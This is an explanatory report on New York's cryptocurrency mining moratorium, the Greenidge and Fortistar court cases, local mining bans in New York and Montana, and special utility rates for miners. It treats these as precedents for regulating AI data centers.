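She tried to fix this in February 2025, three months after the moratorium had lapsed. Her bill, A5353, would have kept the ban on permits in place until a year after the department finished the study. It would also have denied a mine a grid connection if the Public Service Commission or the grid operator found that the connection threatened reliability or affordable rates. The bill text from the New York State Senate lists a referral to the Assembly's Committee on Environmental Conservation, and the bill does not appear to have moved since. It will lapse when the legislative session ends this month.

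Like A5353, Hochul's 2026 order on data centers ties the pause to the completion of a study, so it avoids the gap that opened in November 2024. A slow study would also prolong the pause, and the mining study is now in its fifth year. The department would have to work much faster this time to meet Hochul's estimate of about a year.

### Greenidge and the permit that did not expire

The plant at Dresden, on Seneca Lake, burned coal until March 2011. Greenidge applied in 2014 to reopen it, mostly on natural gas. The department understood that the plant would sell power to the grid at certain times, so its staff found in an environmental review that the plant would "not create a new demand for energy." They issued an air permit that ran from September 2016 to September 6, 2021.

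The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *Decision of the Regional Director* (2024) reproduces the company's figures on mining and emissions at the plant. Mining used about 11% of the plant's output in 2019, 35% in 2020 and 55% in the first half of 2021. Greenhouse gas emissions rose from 64,607 metric tons in 2019 to 374,814 in 2020. Mining does not explain all of that increase, because sales to the grid more than tripled that year.

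When Greenidge applied to renew the permit, the department asked how the plant would be consistent with the Climate Act. Section 7(2) of the act requires state agencies to consider whether a permit or other approval would interfere with the statewide emission limits. If it would, the agency must give a detailed justification and identify alternatives or ways to reduce the harm.

Greenidge replied that it could emit at most 952,968 metric tons a year, including emissions from producing and transporting its gas, and that this was only 0.23% of the state's 2030 target. The company seems to have divided by the state's 1990 emissions instead. The 2030 limit is 245.87 million metric tons, so the share is 0.39%, which is still small but a lot for a single 107-megawatt plant.

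The department refused the renewal on June 30, 2022, nearly five months before the moratorium became law, but the mine kept running. Under section 401(2) of the State Administrative Procedure Act, a permit does not expire while the agency is deciding on a renewal that the holder applied for in time, so that a business doesn't lose its license just because an agency is slow. If the agency refuses, the old permit lasts until the deadline for seeking review in court, or until a later date that the court sets.

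Greenidge operated for more than four years on a permit with an end date of September 2021. In 2023, the first full year after the state refused to renew the permit, the plant emitted 388,000 short tons of carbon dioxide, according to Earthjustice's *New York Supreme Court Upholds DEC’s Authority to Enforce Climate Law*.

The appeal went first to an administrative law judge inside the department, Elizabeth Phillips. Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation* gives the steps. In September 2023 Phillips ruled that the Climate Act allowed the department to refuse a permit, and that its staff had not erred in finding the renewal inconsistent with the emission limits. She left three questions for a hearing:

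- whether something justified renewing the permit in spite of the inconsistency;
- whether alternatives or mitigation measures could reduce or remove it as soon as the permit was issued;
- whether a renewal would burden disadvantaged communities disproportionately.

Phillips also ruled that using the electricity for mining had no bearing on whether the emissions fit within the limits, since a ton of carbon dioxide counts the same whatever produced it. But the department could consider that use when deciding whether the renewal was justified. An agency could apply the same reasoning to a gas-fired AI data center, and would then have to judge what the computing was worth.

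In May 2024 Dereth Glance, a regional director at the department, upheld the refusal and closed the case. Greenidge sued that August, claiming that the department was making itself the state's "de facto climate czar" and had refused the permit because it disapproved of mining. It also asked the court to keep the plant open while the lawsuit continued.

The case went to New York's Supreme Court, a trial court. On November 14, 2024, eight days before the moratorium expired, Judge Vincent Dinolfo ruled partly for each side. He held that the department could deny a permit for inconsistency with the Climate Act and that it had reasonably found such an inconsistency in this case. He also rejected the claim that officials had privately decided that mining was undesirable.

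Dinolfo still annulled the refusal, because the department had stopped once it found an inconsistency and had never assessed whether the plant's operation was justified. That was the first question Phillips had listed for a hearing 14 months earlier. The Energy Mag's *Court Sides with Greenidge, Invalidating DEC’s Denial of Bitcoin Mining Permit* (2024) quotes Dinolfo's conclusion that the final denial was "affected by errors of law and arbitrary and capricious." Both sides claimed a win. In practice, the department had to begin the missing assessment while the plant kept running.

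Greenidge appealed the part about the department's authority, but the two sides settled on November 7, 2025, before the case was decided and about a week before the department was due to hear evidence. Under the terms in Greenidge Generation's *Greenidge, New York State Agree on Historic New Air Permit*, the company would get a new five-year permit after public comment, and would cut its permitted emissions by 44% by 2030 and its actual emissions by 25%.

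The 44% cut in permitted emissions requires a much smaller cut in actual emissions, because the old permit allowed far more than the plant was emitting. If the 44% is measured from the 2016 cap of 641,878 tons a year, the new limit is about 359,000 tons, only some 7% below the plant's 2023 emissions. The 25% cut from actual emissions is a larger reduction, although the company's announcement gives no baseline year for it.

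The agreement angered environmental groups. Earthjustice's *Governor Hochul Abandons NY Climate Law and Communities in Back-Room Deal* criticized the department for abandoning a refusal it had reaffirmed three times. The local electrical workers' union praised the agreement for protecting jobs. Rochester Beacon's *DEC signs agreement with Greenidge, ends legal battle* cites the company's past figure of 40 to 50 full-time positions. Yvonne Taylor of Seneca Lake Guardian, a local group, compared that figure with 60,000 jobs in the region's tourism industry.

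The appeals court dismissed Greenidge's case in February 2026 at the parties' request. Dinolfo's ruling that the department may refuse a permit on climate grounds therefore stands, but no higher court reviewed it in this case.

### The sale of the Fortistar plant

The dispute in North Tonawanda was over a different approval. In 2021 Digihost, which now operates as Digi Power X, agreed to buy the Fortistar plant, a gas-fired "peaker" of about 60 megawatts that had run only when demand was high. Earthjustice, whose lawyers represented opponents of the sale, says the plant had been operating between 10 and 74 days a year.

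New York law requires the Public Service Commission's written consent to such a sale. In April 2021 the companies asked the commission to rule that it did not need to review the sale further, and in 2022 it agreed. Under the Wallkill presumption, the commission skips a full review for lightly regulated power companies unless the sale could reduce competition or raise bills for customers who have no other supplier. The commission did not examine what the plant would emit if it mined cryptocurrency full-time.

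The Clean Air Coalition of Western New York and the Sierra Club sued under the same section of the Climate Act that the department had used against Greenidge. A judge dismissed the case as premature because the commission had not yet answered a request to reconsider, but an appeals court revived it in 2024.

By then Digihost had owned the plant for more than a year. Earthjustice says carbon dioxide emissions rose by as much as 3,500%, though the percentage is so high partly because the plant had hardly run before. Digihost told the state to expect 312,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year, which Earthjustice calculates is more than double the plant's total for 2016 to 2023. Complaints about noise and air quality led the city to adopt its own moratorium in July 2024.

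Justice Richard Platkin annulled the commission's decision on the same day as the Greenidge ruling. According to RTO Insider's *Court Nullifies Sale of NY Peaker to Crypto Miner* (2024), he rejected a claim about harm to disadvantaged communities because the state had not finished designating them when the commission ruled. He also acknowledged that a completed project can make a lawsuit moot, but wrote that the Climate Act allows substantial relief short of undoing the sale.

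The companies appealed without the commission and lost. In *Matter of Clean Air Coalition of Western New York, Inc* (2026), decided on May 28, the Appellate Division of the New York Supreme Court rejected their argument that the commission had never approved anything and had only declared that the sale needed no further review. The court found that the sale required consent and that the declaration had the effect of giving it.

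The companies also cited the commission's assertion that the sale would not interfere with the emission limits because the plant's existing air permit was lawful. The judges called this assertion pro forma, reasoning that a permit from one agency does not show how another agency's decision will affect emissions.

Earthjustice's *Appeals Court Delivers Blow to North Tonawanda Crypto Operation* presents the ruling as a defeat for the mine. Legally it was, but Digihost kept the mine and its plant. The commission has to do the climate analysis it skipped in 2022, and its staff had begun asking for documents by September 2025. If it finds that the sale interferes with the limits, it must look for ways to reduce the damage. That could eventually cost Digihost money or restrict how it runs the plant, but the commission was only starting this work about five years after the companies first applied.

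### What the moratorium added to existing law

A moratorium has one advantage over the Climate Act. The department does not have to show that a particular plant would breach the emission limits, or weigh the plant's benefits, so a rejected applicant has much less to argue about. The state spent more than three years defending its refusal of Greenidge and then settled. It could have refused a new applicant in 2023 because of the filing date alone.

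No such applicant seems to have come forward, so the case for the moratorium depends on companies it may have deterred, which are hard to count. The slump in mining would have discouraged most of them anyway. But Kelles introduced her bill in May 2021, well before the slump, so investors could see a moratorium coming, and some companies may have given up on New York then.

The period after the moratorium gives a partial test. If the law had been holding back many miners, some should have appeared once it ended. In October 2025, 11 months later, *NY lawmakers launch effort to clamp down on crypto mining* (Zhang, 2025) described the same two gas-fired mines and no others. By one measure, mining at a gas plant could be profitable at that time. *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers* (Mantius, 2026) reported that Greenidge spent about 71% of a bitcoin's value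 to mine one in the first half of 2025.

This is weak evidence that there were few new mines for the moratorium to stop. Reopening a plant takes longer than 11 months; Greenidge applied for its permit in 2014 and first fired the main unit in February 2017. Any newcomer would also have known about Greenidge's trouble with the Climate Act, so that older law may have been discouraging new mines before, during and after the moratorium. In that case, the moratorium had even less effect.

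The state may not have needed a new law for the pause. The department cited a paper from Columbia Law School's Sabin Center in its 2022 refusal, arguing that the governor's agencies could already halt these permits under existing law, according to the school's climate blog. Hochul later did something similar with data centers by executive order.

The main obstacle to stopping the mines already running was the rule that let them operate on expired permits. Greenidge and Digihost were both relying on it when Zhang wrote, and Democratic legislators were backing a bill to stop companies from operating that way. Without such a change, a plant that is refused a renewal can keep running for as long as the appeals last. A permanent moratorium with the same renewal rule would have had no more effect on Greenidge than the temporary one did.

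The Climate Act has been the stronger tool so far because it applies to existing plants and to every state agency's decisions, including approvals of a sale. That may change, since Earthjustice, while celebrating the Fortistar ruling, said the state had weakened parts of the act.

The market has hurt Greenidge's mining business more than either law has. In the first half of 2026, the company's cost of mining a bitcoin reached 171.5% of the coin's value. Mantius reported that by August it had no way to repay a $33.1 million loan due at the end of October. It had changed its name to Vulcan Infrastructure and Power in July and announced that it would develop the Dresden site as a data center. Misdary (2026) reported in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* that the company was asking for another 200 megawatts from the grid, and that the department would not say whether Hochul's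 new moratorium applied.

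## What did town and county mining bans achieve?

New York's moratorium covered only mines that burned fuel on site. Towns and counties can go further, because zoning and building rules apply to a mine wherever its electricity comes from. Three have left enough of a record to compare: Plattsburgh and North Tonawanda in New York, and Missoula County in Montana. Each made it harder to open or expand a mine. None closed a mine already running, and in 2026 all three were working on restrictions again, this time with AI data centers in mind.

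| | Plattsburgh | North Tonawanda | Missoula County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High power bills in the winter of 2018 | Noise from a mine at a gas-fired plant | Noise and electricity use at a mine in Bonner |
| Legal form | Moratorium | Moratorium | Emergency zoning, then permanent zoning |
| What it restricted | New or larger mines | New or larger data processing centers, including mines and AI | New or larger mines without new renewable power |
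| Existing mines | Could keep running | Could keep running | Could keep running |
| Length | 18 months planned, just under 12 used | Two years from July 2024, then one more | Emergency rules from April 2019, permanent rules from February 2021 |
| Result | Higher rates and safety rules replaced it | The owner cannot turn the mine into an AI data center for now | The Bonner mine closed in 2020, before the permanent rules |

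### Plattsburgh runs out of cheap power

Plattsburgh owns its electric utility, which gets a fixed allotment of cheap hydropower from the New York Power Authority, a state agency. Once the city uses up its allotment, the utility has to buy more power on the spot market. Mayor Colin Read said in 2018 that this power could cost 50 to 100 times as much. The utility passed the extra cost on to all its customers, so a few very large users could raise bills across the city.

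*Plattsburgh halts cryptocurrency mining* (Adirondack Daily Enterprise, 2018) reports that Coinmint, a company from Puerto Rico, ran mines at two sites that by the city's account used more power than the local Georgia-Pacific paper mill. The city exceeded its power allotment twice that winter. Mold-Rite, a manufacturer with nearly 500 workers in the city, told the council that its bill had risen by $22,000 in a month. Residential bills rose by more than 6% in January, or nearly $10 according to the Congressional Research Service. An unusually cold December and January also raised bills, so the mines caused only part of the increase.

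The council voted unanimously for the moratorium. At the hearing, Coinmint's spokesman had offered to discuss shutting down for a few days whenever the city came close to its power allotment. Such shutdowns would have dealt with the cause of the high bills. The moratorium could only stop the problem from growing, because the two existing mines could still use as much power as before.

Plattsburgh's moratorium seems to have kept some mining out. The manager of the industrial park that housed one of the mines said other cryptocurrency companies wanted to move in and that a moratorium could stall them. Ryan Brienza, whose company Zafra hosted mining machines for other people, said it had prevented him from expanding. But Bitcoin lost more than half its value while the ban was in force, so some of the companies might have dropped their plans anyway. Nobody comparable has said publicly that New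 York State's moratorium stopped them.

Plattsburgh's council lifted the ban early in 2019 by a vote of 5 to 1. Two other measures had replaced it, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Plattsburgh ends crypto-mining ban* (2019). A new state-approved tariff, Rider A, made miners pay when the city exceeded its allotment, and a local law of October 2018 covered electrical safety, heat and ventilation. Peter Ensel, the councilor who voted no, worried that mines would use power that other employers might need. The largest mine drew about 11.5 megawatts, and the utility's manager said it probably had no more than five workers.

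The moratorium was only partly responsible for these rules. The state's utility regulator approved higher rates for mines on the same day that the council voted, so those rates were coming with or without a ban. The moratorium gave the city seven months to write safety rules without more mines arriving. Coinmint kept mining throughout. Electricity Forum's *Cryptocurrency firm in Plattsburgh fights $1 million electric charge* reports that the company spent nearly a year contesting a $1,019,503 security deposit that the utility demanded under the new state rules.

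Eight years later, the city is considering a second moratorium. The City of Plattsburgh's *Local Law P-2 of 2026* (2026) would stop approvals for 12 months for facilities that need 300 kilowatts or more and mainly do mining, AI computing, cloud computing or similar work. That threshold is far below the 50 megawatts at which the governor's order applies. The draft also covers converting existing buildings and reopening closed sites, if the work needs a city permit. The city says, much as it did in 2018, that its zoning has no standards designed for such facilities. Bradley (2026) reported in *Plattsburgh Common Council considering temporary moratorium on “certain high energy use facilities”* that the council would vote on October 15.

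The mayor had introduced a permanent version in May. City of Plattsburgh's *Local Law P-1 of 2026* (2026) would require a bond of at least $1 million against unpaid power bills and a minimum number of full-time workers on site, but would not ban anything. A facility using between 1 and 2 megawatts would need 12 workers, and anything larger would need 18. Because the number stops rising at 2 megawatts, the rule would burden small operators most. A mine as large as the city's biggest in 2019 would have needed fewer than two workers per megawatt, which is still several times as many as it had.

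### North Tonawanda's pause catches an AI data center

North Tonawanda's dispute is over the gas-fired plant that Digihost bought from Fortistar. The courts have since sent the sale back to the state for a climate review. Residents had already been protesting about noise from the mine there when the council voted 5 to 0 for a moratorium in July 2024. The city's zoning code did not list data processing centers as an allowed use, and the council wanted two years to write rules on noise and emissions. It was also waiting for the state's study of mining, a draft of which came out ten months later.

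North Tonawanda Common Council's *Local Law 2024-2 to Adopt a Two-Year Moratorium on Cryptocurrency Mining* (2024) defines data processing centers broadly, to include "facilities housing multiple banks of computers," processors in storage-like containers, server farms, and any similar site used for mining, "Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) processing" or general computing. The reference to AI was deliberate, since the law's preamble cites a forecast that the AI industry's energy use would grow at least tenfold between 2023 and 2026. The city would approve no new centers or expansions of existing ones, but the mine could keep running.

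On June 8, 2026, five weeks before the moratorium was due to end, the company asked the city's planning committee to let it replace the mine with an AI data center in a two-story, 80,000-square-foot building. WBEN's *DigiHost presents plans to transition to AI data center in North Tonawanda* (2026) quotes the company's representative, Dan Rotunno, as saying that the site would go from 20,000 computer fans to none. The data center would have 20 larger cooling fans, a closed cooling loop that used no city water, and emergency diesel generators. The company had already removed many of its mining containers.

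Neighbors did not believe him. Frank Laurendi, an engineer who lives less than a mile away, said that each of the planned computing pods would need two generators, each as loud as 100 decibels, and that the company would have to run them regularly for testing. Mike Polito, another neighbor, argued that switching from mining to AI was itself an expansion and so violated the moratorium.

Eight days after the presentation, the council extended the moratorium by a year, again by 5 to 0. The text (North Tonawanda Common Council, 2026) defines "expansion" to include any increase in processing capacity, but its operative clause bars city officials from reviewing or approving an application for any mine or data center. A conversion that needs a building permit therefore has to wait whether or not it counts as an expansion. If the council had restricted only cryptocurrency mining in 2024, as Plattsburgh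 did in 2018, it would have needed a new law to stop the conversion.

Noise complaints led to the moratorium, but if the company's description is accurate, the moratorium is now delaying a change that would make the site quieter. In the meantime, it does not reduce noise from the existing mine. Nobody outside the company has tested its claim about the fans, and a large data center brings its own problems, so the residents may well be right to want rules first.

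The only exemption available to the owner is for "extraordinary hardship", which the council can grant after a public hearing. Under the law, delay alone does not qualify. The council must consider whether the pause exposes the owner to large debts to someone else or leaves it with no reasonable alternative use for the site. A company that may lawfully keep mining there would probably find it hard to show that it has no reasonable alternative use, unless mining there is no longer profitable.

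North Tonawanda's moratorium produced less in its first two years than the council had hoped. Mayor Austin Tylec set up a steering committee on zoning in August 2025, 13 months into the pause. That November the city adopted a new comprehensive plan, the general document that zoning is supposed to follow. Work on the zoning code itself started in January 2026 and was allotted a year. The city therefore still had no rules for mines or data centers when the moratorium was about to expire, and it had to either extend the moratorium or let the company apply under the old code. Tylec told WBEN that the city had not updated its zoning in decades and was reviewing all of it (*North Tonawanda Extends Moratorium on Data Centers*). Plattsburgh, which had a much smaller job, had finished in seven months.

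### Missoula County asks for new renewable power

Missoula County used emergency zoning rather than a New York-style moratorium. HyperBlock ran a mine in the old Stimson lumber plant at Bonner. Neighbors complained of noise around the clock, and a Missoula city commissioner had protested the mine's electricity use. KPAX's *Missoula County takes emergency steps to control bitcoin mining* (2019) reported that the county commissioners declared an emergency and adopted interim zoning that April. The rules did not affect the existing mine, but HyperBlock planned to triple its size and could now do so only by developing or buying enough renewable energy to offset all of its electricity use.

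The permanent version followed in February 2021. The commissioners adopted it unanimously, according to Missoula Current's *Missoula County clamps down on Crypto mining; requires 100% new renewable power*. New mines must go into industrial districts and use a state-certified recycler for their old machines, and their renewable energy has to be new. The last condition is the strictest, because it rules out buying power from an existing dam. The dam's output would stay the same, so its previous customers would have to get their electricity elsewhere. If they turned to coal, emissions would rise by about as much as if the mine had bought coal power directly. A mine that pays for a new wind farm adds clean electricity to meet its own demand, so it does not push anyone else onto coal.

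The Missoula Current said in an explainer that the rules were "not a moratorium," since a mine that met the conditions could open or grow. In the short term, at least, the practical difference is smaller than it sounds. The same outlet described the emergency version as effectively preventing HyperBlock from expanding, and an operator who came for cheap power may not want to pay for a wind farm. Still, one advantage of a conditional rule over a pause is that it has no end date, so the county did not have to finish a study by a deadline. An operator also knows what it must do to get permission.

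Missoula County never got a good test of its permanent rules. HyperBlock's mine had closed the year before the county adopted them, according to Montana Public Radio's *Missoula County Cryptocurrency Mining Regulations Could Become National Model*. The zoning did not force the closure, because it exempted existing operations. It may have made a bigger mine impossible, but no large mine seems to have applied under the permanent rules, and state law has since limited how far Montana's local governments can single out miners.

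Missoula County's rules now also cover data centers, but the county decided in 2026 that they were out of date. Kidston's *Missoula County to consider temporary ban on new data centers* reported that the county wanted to pause new projects while it studied them. The commissioners then voted for emergency zoning, and the Flathead Beacon said that the county had to start a study within 30 days to verify that there was an emergency. Missoula thus moved from a conditional rule to a pause, the opposite of what Plattsburgh did in 2019.

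### Existing operators keep what they have

All three governments let the mine that had caused the complaints keep operating. This was partly a legal precaution, since an owner who built lawfully can argue for a vested right to continue. It was also because a moratorium, like the state's law, blocks new permits, which a mine that already has its permits doesn't need.

A ban can even benefit a company that is already operating. In Plattsburgh, the ban kept out new miners who would have competed with Coinmint for the limited supply of cheap hydropower. A developer can also get in just before a ban. In August 2026, the Hudson Valley town of Orangetown adopted a data center moratorium that exempts a second site planned by the company DataBank, because the plans were already before the planning board. Residents were unhappy with the result, according to *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with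 data center moratorium* (Guerra, 2026).

A moratorium protects an owner's existing business but not necessarily a new one. Digihost could keep mining in North Tonawanda indefinitely, but by 2026 it wanted to do something else, and the moratorium restricted it as much as any newcomer. Brienza had the same experience on a smaller scale in Plattsburgh. The North Tonawanda law is therefore a more useful precedent for AI than its effect on mining suggests, because AI companies are likely to want bigger buildings and newer equipment every few years, and many of these changes need a permit.

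None of the three governments appears to have published noise measurements from before and after its restrictions, but the restrictions are unlikely to have lowered the noise, because the fans kept running. A town that wants to make an existing site quieter or cleaner needs a different kind of rule, such as a noise limit that applies to everyone, and has to be ready to defend it.

### What a local ban can do for bills and taxes

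Better figures exist on money, though they measure the effect of mining rather than of banning it. Benetton and colleagues studied upstate New York, using the price of Bitcoin to separate miners' influence on electricity prices from other influences. When Bitcoin rises, miners buy more electricity, but ordinary households have no reason to change their use unless their own bills change. The economists estimated how much local power prices moved with Bitcoin's price, and how much households and small businesses cut back when power got more expensive. They then compared people's bills with what they would have been without mining.

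Mining cost the average household $88 a year and the average small business $168. Across upstate New York, this came to $204 million for households and $92 million for small businesses. Local governments collected almost $40 million more in taxes, which offset about 14% of the loss and left residents worse off by $257 million. This figure excludes electricity producers' gains, which were at least $62 million according to the study.

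A town with a mine collected about $6 more in taxes per resident each time Bitcoin's price rose by 100% of its starting level. Bitcoin went from about $600 in 2016 to $7,500 in 2018, which would mean roughly $70 more per resident. That is a substantial sum for a small town, and it helps explain why some local officials welcomed miners while residents complained.

The method depends on nothing else having pushed Bitcoin and electricity prices up together. The winter of 2017–18 might have broken that assumption, because Bitcoin peaked during the cold spell that drove up bills in Plattsburgh. When the economists removed the effects of the weather, the losses were essentially the same. They also had to find the mines by searching local news, since no public register exists, and could have missed some. The exact dollar figures are therefore less certain than the wide gap between the losses and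 the tax gains.

According to the study, a ban in one town may do little to lower that town's electricity bills. Most of upstate New York buys power through a shared grid, where the price depends on the most expensive plant needed to meet demand, so a mine in one place can raise prices in others. The economists found mines in only 15 communities, but households across the region paid higher bills because of them. They expected a ban to mostly push the mine into another town, leaving the first town without the mine's tax revenue, and suggested special prices or quotas instead.

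Plattsburgh is an exception because it had its own utility and a fixed supply of cheap power. Another mine would have used up that supply faster only if it were inside the city. The study's main data come from large investor-owned utilities, so its figures do not capture this kind of local shortage. Towns with municipal utilities have the strongest case for a ban to keep electricity bills down. North Tonawanda's case rests more on noise, air quality and control over land.

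New York towns are making different choices about data centers. Lansing, in the Finger Lakes, voted 3–2 for a ban in November 2026, though it may have needed four votes because of a landowner protest. Two months earlier, the town board in Massena, on the St. Lawrence River, voted 3–2 to clear the way for a 635-megawatt data center, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026). That is about 55 times the load of Plattsburgh's largest mine in 2019. If the project gets past the state's own pause and draws on the shared grid, households in towns that banned data centers could also pay more for electricity.

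## Do higher electricity rates restrain better than bans?

Utilities in New York and Washington State had already tried special electricity prices before Benetton and colleagues suggested them in place of local bans. A special rate can apply to a mine that is already running, which none of the moratoria in New York or Montana did. It can also keep other customers from paying for the mine's power. But it probably does much more to limit how much computing miners build than to limit AI developers, who spend far more on chips than on electricity.

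### How a utility sets its rates

A utility divides the yearly cost of running its system among rate classes, which are groups of customers who use electricity in similar ways. Households usually form one class and factories another. The public utility district of Grant County, Washington, had 15 rate schedules before 2017, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Renewed Motion for Summary Judgment* (2020).

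Large customers usually pay separately for their peak use and their total use. Chelan PUD, a public utility district in another part of central Washington, bills miners a basic monthly fee plus charges for peak demand and energy used. The demand charge helps pay for lines and transformers, which must be big enough for the customer's busiest hour. The district tells miners to expect a bill of about $4,500 a month for every 100 kilowatts, or about 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for a mine that never stops.

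Regulators divide costs among classes of customers by cost causation, the principle that the class that causes a cost should pay it. Suppose a village uses 10 megawatts of hydropower that costs 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. A mine then asks for another 5 megawatts, which the utility has to buy on the market at 8 cents. If the utility averages the two, everyone pays 4 cents, twice what the households paid before. If it charges the mine for the extra power, the mine pays 8 cents and the households still pay 2.

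Utility laws in the United States and Canada also generally require rates to be reasonable and not "unduly" discriminatory. A utility may charge two customers different prices if they differ in some way that affects its costs, but not because officials dislike what one of them does with the power. *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)*, a 2025 decision of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, gives several examples. In 1907 Canada's Supreme Court ruled against a city that charged distilleries more for water than it charged other customers. In 2015 British Columbia's utilities commission approved a special rate for ships that plug in at port, since they use power differently from other customers. In 2017 it rejected a discount for low-income households because the discount was based on who the customers were, not how they used electricity.

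This test helps a utility justify charging miners more by pointing to the costs and risks they bring. It also limits the surcharge, since the utility cannot simply set it high enough to drive miners away.

### New York makes dense users pay for the power they add

The New York Municipal Power Agency requested New York's mining rate. The agency buys extra power for 36 city and village utilities, including Plattsburgh's, when their cheap hydropower runs short. Mines accounted for as much as 33% of some municipal utilities' demand, according to *Bitcoin Miners Can Now Be Charged Extra for Electricity* (Morris, 2018).

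New York Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Tariff Amendments with Modifications* (2018) gives the agency's examples. Two mines with a combined demand of just over 11 megawatts had raised Plattsburgh's energy costs by more than $200,000 in January. The agency estimated that a single 5-megawatt mine in the village of Akron would raise the cost of power by 54% and the average household's total bill by about 30%. The effect would be greater in Akron than in Plattsburgh because a mine of that size is very large relative to a village's other demand. The agency's systems ranged from 1.5 megawatts to Plattsburgh's 122.

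The commission approved the rate, called Rider A, with some changes. The rate does not mention cryptocurrency and applies to any customer that uses more than 250 kilowatt-hours a year per square foot and needs more than 300 kilowatts. Among ordinary customers, a packaging company had the highest density, at about 150 kilowatt-hours per square foot. A modern AI data center would far exceed the density threshold, since one 20-kilowatt rack running all year would reach it even with 700 square feet to itself.

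Customers who qualify for the state's economic development power are exempt. An existing business needs at least 50 jobs per megawatt to qualify, and the state judges new businesses case by case. By that standard, Plattsburgh's largest mine, which had a handful of workers, would have needed about 575.

The terms are in New York Municipal Power Agency's *Rates and Charges for Customers Requesting High Density Load ("HDL") Service* (2018). A customer under Rider A has to

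- pay for a study of whether the utility can serve it safely;
- pay in cash for any new equipment before the utility builds it;
- post security worth two months of its estimated bills;
- cover the cost of the extra power the utility buys for such customers.

The customer can get its equipment payment back over ten years, at no more than a tenth a year. If it leaves after three years, the utility keeps at least 70% of the money, so households do not pay for an unused substation.

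In Plattsburgh, Coinmint contested a security deposit of about $1 million. Because the deposit covered two months' bills, the utility must have expected the company to owe about $510,000 a month. Coinmint kept mining, so the new terms did not force it out.

Rider A took effect 36 days after the agency filed it. The commission skipped the usual comment period because it thought each month of delay would shift more costs to other customers. North Tonawanda, by contrast, is still writing zoning rules more than two years into its moratorium. Unlike the moratoria, Rider A also covers existing customers. But a rate affects only companies that buy power from the utility, so it could not have applied to a plant like Greenidge that generates its own.

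### Two counties in Washington

Chelan County's utility combined a pause with a special rate. Its first pause, on new loads of 1 megawatt or more, began in December 2014, according to Clearing Up's *Rise in Bitcoin Mining Has Chelan PUD Considering New Rate Class* (2015). A second began on March 19, 2018. The Bond Buyer's *Power-hungry bitcoin miners offer risks and rewards for Washington utilities* reported that four mining companies had each asked for 100 megawatts by then. The utility's engineers thought the main corridor had a total transmission capacity of about 100 megawatts.

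Utility staff wanted a rate that would leave existing customers "neutral to positive," as one official put it in The Wenatchee World's *PUD proposes new cryptocurrency rates* (2018). They put miners in a separate class because they saw mining as more volatile than other dense loads. *Cryptocurrency defined* (McDaniels, 2018) summed up the definition as "If it looks and acts like Bitcoin mining, it is." The new rate and upfront equipment charges took effect on April 1, 2019, and the utility began accepting new applications the same day (Lake Chelan Now, *Moratorium on new requests to end the same day*). The pause had lasted just over a year.

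The utility has since put data centers in the same top class as miners. KPQ's *Chelan PUD Changes Rates For Bitcoin Miners and Data Centers* reported that their rate would rise substantially once their combined use reached 10 megawatts. A newcomer can therefore raise the rate for everyone in the class, so companies already in it have a reason to oppose new entrants.

Grant County did not declare a moratorium. Its utility said miners asked for 1,500 megawatts in 2017, when its average load was 600. The miners later said the utility had inflated this number and had not realistically estimated how many of them would come. They may have been right, since companies looking for cheap power often ask several utilities at once. The utility set up two queues and served ordinary customers first. Miners could still apply, but for those at the back, the wait may have felt much like a moratorium.

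It also created a class called "Evolving Industries," which it defined by three kinds of risk:

- Regulatory risk means that a change in the law could make the industry unviable.
- Business risk means that an unproven industry depends heavily on the value of one product.
- Concentration risk means that one industry takes up too much of the utility's load. The utility starts to assess this when the industry's existing and requested load passes 5% of the total.

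When customers use more power, the Grant County utility's supply contract obliges it to buy more energy permanently. If the miners then leave, the utility has to sell the surplus, and the remaining customers pay for any loss. They would also pay for the lines and substations that the miners no longer need.

The utility raised the rate in three steps. Northwest News Network's *Cryptocurrency Miners Go to Federal Court to Block Crippling Electric Rate Hike* reported final rates of 13.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for small miners and 7.9 cents for large ones, about double the regular rates. Some miners stayed and later argued before the commissioners against another increase, which would have raised the demand charge from $19 to $29.13 per kilowatt, according to KPQ's *Bitcoin Miners Ask Grant PUD to Reconsider Energy Rate Increases*. For a mine that runs all the time, that would have added about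 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### What the miners' lawsuit settled

Miners led by Blocktree Properties sued Grant County's utility in federal court in December 2018. Judge Rosanna Malouf Peterson refused to block the rate during the case, and in March 2020 she ruled for the utility on every federal claim. The Ninth Circuit appeals court affirmed her decision a year later, in a case by then named after another miner, Cytline (Energy News Digest, *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Affirms Special Grant PUD Power Rate*, 2021).

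The miners first argued that the rate took their property without due process by destroying the value of their investments. Peterson replied that this reasoning would turn anything worth money into a constitutional right. The miners also relied on cases that forbid "confiscatory" rates, but those cases protect utilities from having to sell power too cheaply and don't protect customers from paying too much.

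The miners then argued they deserved a formal hearing because the rate applied only to them. Peterson saw some merit in this, but the Supreme Court decided in a 1908 railway fare case that setting a rate is a legislative act, and the constitutional right to a hearing does not apply to legislation. The utility had in any case discussed the rate at 11 public meetings, and miners spoke at many of them.

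The miners also argued that the rate burdened interstate commerce because the industry could not survive if other utilities copied it. Peterson found that the rate treated miners from Washington and elsewhere alike, and that the Commerce Clause does not protect an industry's profits or even its existence. The last federal claim relied on a section of the Federal Power Act that requires reasonable and nondiscriminatory rates. Peterson held that this section leaves enforcement to regulators and gives customers no right to sue.

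Washington has a similar law requiring public utility districts to charge fair and nondiscriminatory rates. But the state's supreme court ruled in 1978 that customers cannot enforce it in court, because the legislature gave the districts full authority over their rates. Peterson dismissed the miners' state-law claims but let them refile in state court, so the federal courts never decided whether 7.9 cents was a fair price.

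An AI developer that objected to a special rate in Grant County would face most of the same obstacles. The outcome could differ for a utility whose rates need a regulator's approval. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale power sales, rejected one utility's proposed mining rate in 2024, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Energy Law Month in Review*.

### British Columbia refuses to connect new mines

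In December 2022 British Columbia's cabinet went further than a surcharge and ordered an 18-month pause on new and pending mining connections. BC Hydro, the government-owned utility that supplies about 95% of the province's electricity, had projected a surplus until around 2031. But by 2022 miners had asked for 16 million megawatt-hours a year, as much as 1.5 million homes use.

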